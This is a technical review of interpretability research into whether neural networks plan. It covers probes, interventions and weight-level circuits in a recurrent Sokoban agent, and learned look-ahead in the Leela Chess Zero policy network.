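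They then tested whether the agent stores a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later from an entire layer of its memory. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes, but were only a little better than the raw-board control. The agent's plan therefore appears to be a map with arrows on it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that box arrows don't specify which box to push first or how to walk from one box to the next.

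The failure of the move-list probes is weaker evidence than the success of the map probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes research on probes and notes that a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't read the property where the researcher looked. The agent could still store a list of moves there in a more complicated code. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a linear code.

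The map format may help explain an earlier result. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained several Sokoban agents for 25 million steps each, then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, the predictor's accuracy was 40% when it was given only the board and the current move, and 87% when it was also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. For the DRC, adding the agent's memory to the predictor's input improved accuracy only moderately.

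Using the agent's internal activity also moderately improved prediction for IMPALA, a convolutional agent without memory that the researchers classed as non-planning. They offered two explanations for the gains without choosing between them: the activity might contain plans, or it might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's result makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, so better prediction from an agent's internals isn't enough to establish that the agent has a plan. However, IMPALA may also have planned more than the researchers' classification would imply.

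In another test, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The internal activity of the DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the colour had no effect on reward and the agents had no reason to track it. Simulating these agents in a separately trained model of Sokoban worked much better, both for the blue square and for the next five moves. A good simulator may be more useful than a probe to somebody who only wants to know what an agent will do. But it doesn't reveal how the agent chooses, and its advantage in predicting moves shrank when the researchers made it inaccurate.

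Choosing concepts is much harder outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food and avoids ghosts. They found little sign that it represented agent approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they decoded which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They couldn't tell whether the agent also stored directions, perhaps spread over neighbouring squares.

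In Mini PacMan, the decoded paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and their length varied. The researchers suspect that the 16-step concept only correlates with whatever the agent uses, and they report no interventions in this game. Trying concepts until one scores well is a reasonable start, but it makes a good score less surprising. The case for planning is therefore much weaker here than in Sokoban.

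### Watching the plan form

The probes can read the DRC's memory after every pass, not only when it moves. Bush and colleagues used them to plot how the decoded box routes developed in hand-made levels. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the two often met in the middle. Several routes could grow during the same pass.

Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. It can be very efficient when both the starting points and the goals are known, as in Sokoban. A standard search program extends one branch at a time, but a network that applies the same filters to every square simultaneously can easily grow many routes at once.

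The planned routes also changed when they wouldn't have worked. In one level, the first decoded plan took a box down a short corridor to the central target. Pushing the box into the corridor would have blocked it, so the agent couldn't have reached the side of the box it next had to push from, or another box and target beyond. Over the next few passes, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, the plan initially sent two boxes to the leftmost target. One of them couldn't reach any other target, and by the fifth pass the plan sent the other box elsewhere.

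Changes to the board itself gave mixed results. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the game had started, the plan switched to another route in all five published examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched in only three out of five. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. When shown boards without its own figure, the agent still formed routes from boxes to targets, though on some boards the routes later vanished.

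The averages are more reliable than these examples. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra passes, and decoded the plan after each pass. The decoded plan's macro F1 score rose over the 15 passes in every layer. This score measures how well the plan matches what the agent later does, so a bad plan that the agent follows would also score well. But the same agent solves more levels when it has time to think, which suggests that the plans are improving.

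In a further experiment, the researchers built levels with a box and a target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The agent can fill the near target at once, but this blocks the corridor and loses the game. The agent solved at least half the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two steps to do so when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, a path grew back from the far end. When it reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way.

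A fixed rule against filling a target at the mouth of a corridor wouldn't need more time for a longer corridor. A rule that passed a warning from square to square would need more, but that is already close to a backward search.

Decoded plans also help explain why the agent walks in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues compared circling with other play at the same point in a game. When a circle began, the plan had an F1 score of about 51%, compared with 68% otherwise. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circling and 0.60 outside it. The agent seems to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves while it circles. Some of the faster improvement may be due to the lower starting point.

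### Changing the plan

To test whether the decoded routes influence the agent's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to reach the same result. In one type, the agent had to walk to a distant part of the board, and in the other, it had to push a box to a target. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. The agent normally took the short way in both.

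To steer the agent onto the long route, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" at every step to the memory at squares along the short route. At the square where the long route starts, they also added the weights for the appropriate direction until the agent had walked onto that square or pushed the box off it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table also gives results for random weights.

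| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights were surprisingly good at changing the agent's route. Their success rate varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets, so some sets must have worked often. Perhaps any repeated interference with the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest result in the table is for box routes in layer 3, where the probe weights succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones. The difference for box routes in layer 1 is much smaller.

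Bush and colleagues also made the agent play better, which is harder to explain as the effect of damage. They used 200 levels with the same corridor trap, none of which the agent solved without thinking time. In some trials, they added the weights for walking into the corridor to the memory at the corridor's entrance. In others, they added the weights for pushing the near box aside. Either change could make the agent solve levels it otherwise lost, as extra thinking time does.

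The two changes worked best in different layers. In layer 2, the walking weights were highly effective, while the box weights did no better than random ones. In layer 3, the box weights were more effective than the walking weights. The researchers suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its planned walk and its planned pushes in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3.

Taufeeque and colleagues object that hand-made levels with two convenient routes are an easy test. They intervened at about 24,000 points in ordinary hard levels and tried to change arbitrary steps of the plan. Adding the probe's weights was too crude for these levels, so they used a more exact method. If p is the probe's weights for the desired direction and h is the memory, they replaced h with

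h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the direction's score to a chosen strength α. They also set the scores of the competing labels to zero.

The agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have trapped the box, and the agent tended to resist such pushes. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap, which raised the figure to 82.5%. This measure is generous because it allows three attempts, but one would also expect an agent that plans to resist pushes that trap the box.

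For the agent's own direction of movement, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. These are far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues reported, but differences between the levels used probably explain much of the gap. In a hand-made level with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues could also make their agent take either one. They think the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses its planned walk as secondary guidance.

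Even for the box plan, the researchers usually had to keep intervening to maintain a change. When they stopped, the agent tended to form a better plan and follow it. They had edited only one square at a time, so the agent's memory of the other squares may still have encoded the original route.

### Plans during training and in other networks

If thinking time helps the agent because of the decoded routes, the routes and the benefit should appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it solved only when given five thinking steps. Copies whose routes could be decoded more accurately also gained more from thinking. The gain became reliable only once the final layer represented the routes fairly well, and it was largest in copies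 whose decoded plans improved most during the thinking steps.

We would expect this if the agent uses the routes to plan, but many abilities improve together early in training. A more consistent agent is also easier to predict, which alone would raise the probe scores. The interventions are better evidence that the routes affect what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues also found decodable plans in two other versions of the DRC, one with one layer and nine passes per move, and another with nine layers and a single pass. In both, adding the probe's weights could change the agent's route. The nine-layer network represented the plan clearly only in layers 6 to 9.

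They also examined a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory, but call this evidence preliminary. Box routes became easier to decode up to about block 10, and the agent's own route up to about block 16. The network seems to compute the boxes' routes first and then the agent's. Interventions at the first block were highly successful, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in their own ResNet. Its box probe had an F1 score of 84.5%, close to their DRC's, and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. This network has no memory, so it has to work out its plan again before every move, and waiting doesn't improve the plan. An agent can therefore have a long plan and still fail the thinking-time test.

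All these agents play on small grids, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports structured, planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents that search for food in large arenas with predators. This extends the behavioural evidence to a richer setting, but "planning-like" is a looser standard than Bush and colleagues set for Sokoban.

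### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. The steering experiments show that routes guide the agent's actions, but the results would have been the same if the agent had arrived at those routes without evaluating anything. The direct evidence for evaluation consists mostly of selected levels in which a bad route appears and is then replaced by a better one. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and support it with the levels where they added walls and with the corridor experiment. The corridor experiment is the stronger support because it uses 80 levels of each length and tests a prediction that could have failed.

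Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a more demanding kind of evaluation. They define search as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and choosing the one with the highest value. If the DRC did this, its memory might contain a value for each competing plan. They trained probes to predict the agent's overall value estimate. Probes that read the whole board explained about 98% or more of the variation, but they could have done so by counting the squares the agent still had to cross, since each step carries a fixed penalty. Probes that read single squares explained between 41% and 79%, and the researchers saw no sign of separate values for separate plans.

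They conclude that the DRC doesn't search in this sense, but with low confidence, which is appropriate because a failed linear probe is weak evidence. They also report a level in which two boxes compete for one target. The agent puts one box on the target, takes it off to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. Such failures are rare, but they show that the agent's way of resolving conflicts is far from complete.

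Much of the disagreement is about how much an agent must evaluate its options to count as planning. A network that abandons a route because a box would jam has predicted a consequence and acted on it, even if it never assigned the route a value. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning but not Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, uses the cautious term "planning-compatible" for internal activity from which a probe can predict later words. The term would also suit the Sokoban probe scores alone, but the interventions justify a stronger one because they show that the agent follows the decoded routes. The network's weights are firmer evidence of how the agent rejects a bad route than selected examples are. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) use them in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* to trace how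 a negative signal at an obstacle travels back along a planned route and erases its last few steps.

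## Reading the planning procedure from the network's weights

A DRC's internal activity differs from level to level, but its weights are fixed after training. A rule found in the weights therefore applies to every level, including levels nobody has examined. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for such rules in a DRC(3,3) that had learned Sokoban from reward over two billion steps. They released a first version of their results in 2025 and presented the final one at the ICLR 2026 conference.

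The network has about 1.28 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the 2019 language model GPT-2 small. Even so, the researchers had to do much of the work by hand. Several popular automatic methods, such as pruning the network and breaking its activity down into sparse features, did not work well. The researchers made much more progress by looking at the activity one channel at a time.

### Path channels

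Each layer of the DRC holds 32 numbers for every square. The values of one of those numbers across all the squares form a channel, which researchers can display as a picture of the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total.

Many of these channels directly represent the agent's future moves. The researchers call these path channels. In one of them, a strong value at a square means that the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Bush and colleagues' probes had to combine 32 numbers to recover the direction of a push, whereas a path channel represents it with a single number.

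The channels are untidy. Some use negative values to mark a planned move, and many are displaced, so that the plan for one square appears a square or two away. The researchers estimated each channel's displacement and corrected for it. They then sorted the channels into groups:

| Group | Channels | What the activity marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction |
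| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent itself will move in a given direction |
| Combined plan | 29 | Planned moves in several directions, mixed together |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing clear |

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board and the future moves of the agent and boxes. For the box channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.66. It fell to 0.21 when they used only the current board, so these channels mostly represent future moves.

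The other labels fit less closely. The correlation was 0.48 for the combined channels, not much higher than the 0.40 for the unlabelled ones. For the unlabelled channels, the correlation using information about the present board was only 0.16, so some of them probably hold parts of the plan too.

### Two boxes crossing the same square

A map with one arrow per square can't represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The DRC solves this by using separate channels for the near and distant future. The short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves. The long-term channels, which include seven of the twenty box channels, cover roughly the forty moves after that.

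Suppose the agent will push one box right from square X in five moves' time, and another box down from X in thirty. The short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at X. While the short-term "right" channel is active there, it inhibits the short-term "down" channel, so the later push can't interfere with the earlier one.

After the first push, the agent receives a new picture of the board. Filters that detect the agent and the boxes respond to their new positions with a value opposite in sign to the plan, which deletes the completed move from the plan. This ends the inhibition at X. Activity then flows from the long-term "down" channel into the short-term one, and the second push becomes part of the immediate plan.

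### Growing a route

A route starts from seeds, the initial activity produced by encoder filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent a few squares away. In the "right" channels, a box activates squares to its right, where it would travel, and a target activates the squares to its left, from which a box would arrive.

Small filters, or kernels, then extend these seeds. A forward kernel in a "right" channel spreads activity from a square to the one on its right, because a box pushed right ends up there. A backward kernel spreads activity to the left, because a box must reach a square before it can leave it. The researchers call these plan extension kernels. Other kernels handle turns by spreading activity from one direction's channel to another's, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

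Here is a simplified example. A straight corridor has squares numbered from left to right, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 9. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 8. If r_k is the activity of the "right" channel at square k, one round of extension is roughly

new r_k = seed_k + w·r_{k−1} + w·r_{k+1} − block_k

where w is the strength of the extension kernels and block_k is a penalty at squares the route can't use. The term with r_{k−1} extends the route forward from the box, and the one with r_{k+1} extends it backward from the target. (The real network also passes everything through its gates, which this leaves out.)

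If the encoder seeds squares 1 and 8, the route grows like this:

| Pass | Squares in the route |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 |

The two segments meet after three passes, whereas extension from the box alone would take seven. Bush and colleagues had seen decoded routes grow from both ends in selected levels, and the kernels explain why.

The forward kernel would extend the route into square 9 and past it, but the encoder and the channels that mark targets add a negative value at the target, which cancels the activity arriving there. Walls and other obstacles stop routes in the same way. The real network can extend a route by more than one square before each move, because several layers hold channels for the same direction and each can add a square.

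### Backing out of a dead end

Now suppose there is a wall on square 6, and the box can also leave the corridor downwards at square 3 and reach the target by a longer way. The route from the box has already grown straight ahead to square 5, with an activity of 1 at each square. The wall adds −3 at square 6.

The backward kernel, which normally extends a route from the target towards the box, also spreads negative values. With w set to 1, and counting only the negative signal as it travels left, square 5 goes from 1 to −2, square 4 from 1 to −1, and square 3 from 1 to 0. This erases the last few steps of the route, along with the "right" activity at square 3 that was suppressing the turn. The "down" channel can then take over at square 3, and a new route grows from there. On the other side of the wall, the forward kernel erases the segment that had grown backward from the target.

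The researchers observed this in a level twenty squares wide. A route growing back from the target went straight through a junction, turned at a wall, and then ran into another wall. Negative activity spread back to the junction, the alternative turn became active, and the new route joined the one growing from the box.

They then reran the level but forced the values at the wall to be positive. The route no longer retreated, and the network tried to connect the box to the target through the wall. This is much better evidence than watching a bad route disappear, because it identifies the signal that removes the route.

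They also tested the mechanism on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive stopped the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones, so backtracking of this kind explains most of the sudden losses in distant plans and about half of those in immediate ones. The researchers point out that negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as avoiding moves that would trap a box.

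### Choosing a route and making a move

When two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, the short-term channels for those directions inhibit each other. A small advantage grows until only one direction remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

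The network chooses between routes by the strength of their activity, which doesn't measure how good a route is. In one experiment, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each stopping two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because the activity that reached the target along it was stronger. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. Training penalized every step, but the agent normally takes short routes because they connect to the target first.

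To act on the chosen route, the network converts planned box movements into agent movements. For example, a kernel copies each planned downward push into an agent channel one square higher, where the agent must stand to make the push. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which also connect the agent to the box. Four next-action channels, one for each direction, then pick out the planned move at the agent's current square. Four more channels spread that signal over the whole board for the output layer to read.

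### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, clearing their memory should make the agent solve fewer levels. The researchers cleared the memory of 59 path channels, and the success rate on medium levels dropped by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels, which include the next-action ones, dropped it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, they also cleared 37 path channels chosen at random. This dropped the success rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as clearing the 37 other channels.

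The agent still solved many levels without its stored plan, presumably because it can form a new one before each move. Clearing the other channels caused a smaller drop in performance, which suggests that they also hold some useful information.

The researchers also redirected the agent by changing the movement channels directly, which worked 88% of the time. Their earlier changes using probe weights had worked less often, especially for the agent's own movement. The trials may not be strictly comparable, but the channels seem to give at least as much control as the probes.

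Another test explains why the DRC in the group's earlier study failed zig-zag levels larger than 15×15. Activity in the path channels fades as a route gets longer, and on large boards it disappears after 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained on small boards, which did not require kernels strong enough to carry activity further.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the kernels that update the network's hidden state by 1.2, without further training, a method they call weight steering. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, which it had previously failed even at 30×30. This is probably the most impressive test of the account, because the researchers used the account to diagnose a failure and then fix it.

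However, the fix strengthened all the kernels that read the hidden state, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well. Larger increases didn't always help. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack, while activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

All of this evidence comes from one trained network. The researchers are fairly confident that any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by reward alone would learn the same procedure, because separately trained ones perform similarly and benefit from extra thinking time. They accept they can't prove this.

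### Is this a transition model?

The first version's title mentioned a transition model and a value function. The final title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, mentions neither, and the published abstract correctly limits its claim to part of a learned transition model.

The extension kernels encode the fact that a box pushed right from square k moves to square k+1, which is an important part of a transition model. The negative values at walls add another part by marking pushes that can't happen. These facts are in the weights, and the network uses them to form a route, so they are more than a representation of the current board.

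But a state in Sokoban includes the positions of the agent and all the boxes. The path channels overlay moves from many different times on one map. Nothing in the account shows that the network produces the complete board that would result from three pushes, or that it predicts the result of an arbitrary move outside every route.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out what a complete model would require. Let r convert a real state s into the model's internal code, f be the real effect of an action a, and f̂ be the model's prediction. The model is faithful if

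f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and action, and if r never gives two different states the same code. In other words, predicting from the code must give the same result as taking the action and then encoding what happened, and the code must lose nothing. The extension kernels are far from meeting this standard.

Many models that people build on purpose are also incomplete. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems with explicit world models on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and none solved them by modelling the dynamics faithfully. Some earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. A partial model can evidently be enough to act well, so an incomplete model is no reason to deny that the DRC plans.

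The clear pattern, in which activity moves one square in the channel's direction, appears when the researchers average many kernels of the same type. Most of the individual kernels they display for extending downward pushes don't show it clearly. The network may well spread the operation over many imperfect kernels that add up to the right effect, and the tests support this. The simple rule in the corridor example is therefore a summary of the weights, and nobody would find it in any one of them.

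### Is this evaluation?

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The DRC does this in a limited way. It extends a route to a square where the box can't go, and the resulting negative signal removes the moves that led there. When researchers reverse the signal, the route goes through the wall, which shows that the network normally rejects the route because of the predicted collision.

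One might object that every step is local. No part of the network surveys a whole route, and each kernel only passes a number to the next square. But value iteration, a standard planning method, is local too. It repeatedly updates the value V of each state from the states one action away:

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Each update covers only one step, but repeated updates carry information about distant rewards back to the current state. If this procedure counts as planning, the DRC's small kernels don't rule out that the DRC plans.

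The better objection is that a path channel's activity mostly reflects whether a route connects and how strongly the signal has spread along it, whereas V in value iteration estimates future reward. The experiment with the 13-square route shows that this activity can favour the worse of two workable routes. The DRC therefore evaluates whether a route is possible much more clearly than whether it is better than another.

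*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The slides present the DRC as a concrete example of a "mesa-optimizer", an AI safety term for a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal, which may differ from the one it was trained on. The researchers say they can identify only "sort of a value function".

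The DRC considers several partial routes and selects among them. It picks the best one only if "best" means the route that connects first, with the strongest signal. The researchers accept this criterion and regard the missing penalty for length as a harmless difference between the network's goal and its reward. A more cautious reading is that the network has a procedure for finding workable routes and prefers short ones as a by-product of how that procedure runs.

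*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier project that led to this research, shows how simple such a procedure may be. It describes a small network that solves mazes by marking dead ends as negative and spreading the mark back to the last junction, until only the correct path remains. The network can connect any two points in a maze, which technically makes it a learned optimizer, but the write-up notes that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers. The DRC handles a wider range of problems, because it must coordinate several boxes and its own movements, but its goals are still all of one kind.

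### What the account leaves out

Negative values at walls can't explain every change of plan in Sokoban. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent gave up a short route that would have blocked its own way, although no wall stood in front of the box. To make that change, the network would have to combine the box's route with the agent's. The known kernels between the channels for these routes explain how the agent follows a box's route better than they explain how it discovers that the route would shut it out.

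The researchers also can't explain when the agent switches between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, then returns to the first to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason. Some of these choices may depend on the 21 unlabelled channels, or on rules of thumb that operate alongside the route-finding procedure.

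It is also unclear how far the procedure depends on the DRC's design. The DRC's memory is laid out like the board, and its small filters move information from square to square, which makes it easy to learn to extend a route one square at a time. A transformer or a network with a flat memory might learn a quite different procedure. The ResNets in which researchers have decoded plans use similar filters, but nobody has traced the procedure through their weights.

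Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a related design in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. Their Sokoban agents use ConvLSTM modules side by side within each layer and make a single pass through the layers before each move. They used probes to compare how much of the agent's future movement they could decode from two-layer and four-layer networks. The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well.

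We would expect this if each layer can extend a route only a short distance, so a shallow network needs more moves to finish it. But Anokhin and colleagues didn't examine the weights, and other ways of building a plan gradually would produce the same pattern.

Automating this kind of analysis would make it easier to extend to more networks, and the slides propose the DRC as a test case. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried something close to this. They gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed plans and how the plans guided its behaviour. Without internet access or human help, the team rediscovered on average 8.3 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had taken from Bush and colleagues' paper, while other automated research systems managed about two at most. The team did best at choosing concepts and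 training probes for them. It had more trouble with intervening on the network and explaining the mechanism, and it didn't discover that the routes grow from both ends.

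## Checking whether look-ahead decides the move in a chess network

When researchers changed the plan inside a Sokoban agent, its route often changed too. This shows that a plan can steer an agent, but an agent can also have a good plan and act on something else, as a chess network does in thousands of positions.

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. The full engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does. The research described here mostly concerns the policy network alone, which processes a position in a single pass and gives a probability for every legal move. Without search, a Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far above those of most amateurs.

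Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agents about what reward alone can produce. Its developers trained the policy to match a tree search that used the true rules of chess. For each training position, the target was the share of the search's visits that went to each move. Because Leela learned from a planner, it is close to the copycat in Guez and colleagues' thought experiment, and it may have learned some of the planning or only the moves. Its input also includes part of the rules, in the form of a list, for each square, of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

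### Patching one position

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares, and outputs 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The final score for a move depends on the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

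Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for traces of later moves in these numbers. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a run on a slightly different input. In one of their positions, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves.

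To patch this position, the researchers first run the network on a copy of the board changed at h6 so that the knight move no longer works. Then they run it on the original board, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If this makes the knight move much less likely, that square held information the network needed at that layer. They repeat this for every square and layer.

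The most important square in the early layers is h6, because that is where the two boards differ. In the late layers it is g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers it is h4, although the rook won't get there until the third move.

Some changes to a board spoil a move for obvious reasons, such as a new pawn that attacks the landing square. To avoid these, Jenner and colleagues looked for changes that made Leela less likely to choose the best move but hardly affected a much smaller and weaker network. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but the weaker network did poorly on.

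They measured the effect of each patch in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

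### How the information travels

Each attention head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. It often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

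Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was by one of these pieces, they stopped that piece's heads from passing on information from the square where it would land. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet, which is a small part of a transition model.

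The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each candidate square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c

where h_y is the activity at y, h_1 is the activity at the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe managed only 15% on a network with random weights, so it can't have been working out the answer by itself.

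The results of these tests are consistent, but they come from a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were much weaker in the puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each position, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines.

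### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed the effects out to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth) and found that they weaken for moves further ahead. Probes predicted the seventh move's landing square with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

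The effects also depend on which moves land on the same square. The fifth move's square matters a lot if the opponent has just captured the player's piece and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters less if the last three moves all land on different squares, and hardly at all if the player lands where the opponent has just moved. The same is true of the third move's square, and head 12 in layer 12 seems to carry information back from both moves.

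This could mean that Leela reuses one look-ahead mechanism at different distances, or that it has learned to recognize a common type of sacrifice wherever it occurs in a line. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

To check whether Leela compares lines, Cruz collected 609 positions in which it gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines. The effects were smaller, though, than in puzzles with one clear solution.

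Neither study found much direct effect from the squares of the opponent's replies, unless they were also squares of the player's own moves. This is odd for a chess planner, since a plan that ignores the replies is usually bad. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles were too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Cruz's probes could read the replies to some extent, so Leela may use them in a way that patching doesn't detect.

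### Puzzles that Leela solves and then drops

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) studies puzzles that Leela gets wrong, whereas Jenner and colleagues studied ones it gets right. To see which move Leela favours after each layer, it uses the logit lens, a method that switches off everything the later layers add and lets the network's output stage turn what is left into move probabilities. Leela has an Elo rating of 1,670 when its moves are chosen this way one layer before the end, and 2,268 with all its layers.

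In many puzzles, Leela ranked the correct move highest after some earlier layer but not after the final one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept only puzzles in which Leela would play all the player's later moves correctly once the correct first move had been made.

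In one example, Black can force checkmate in two by sacrificing the queen on f1. The probability of this move is 88% two layers before the end, 31% one layer later, and 6% in the final output. Leela's first choice is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses. The network's separate estimate of who will win gives Black a 99.8% chance after the sacrifice and no more than 0.3% after any other move, so checking that estimate after each possible move would have been enough to find the win.

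| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Median probability of correct move, one layer before the end | 26% | 47% |
| Median probability of correct move, final output | 16% | 80% |
| Average share of search visits on correct move | 93% | 95% |

The last row of the table tests whether training caused the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues ran every puzzle through the search that produces Leela's training targets. In 99.4% of forgotten puzzles, the search visited the correct move more than any other. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela towards the solution, but they were probably not in its training data.

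### Was look-ahead behind the dropped solutions?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. Using patching, they detected look-ahead, by their threshold, in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test. The connection in head 12 of layer 12 was also active. In the queen sacrifice, cutting it reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

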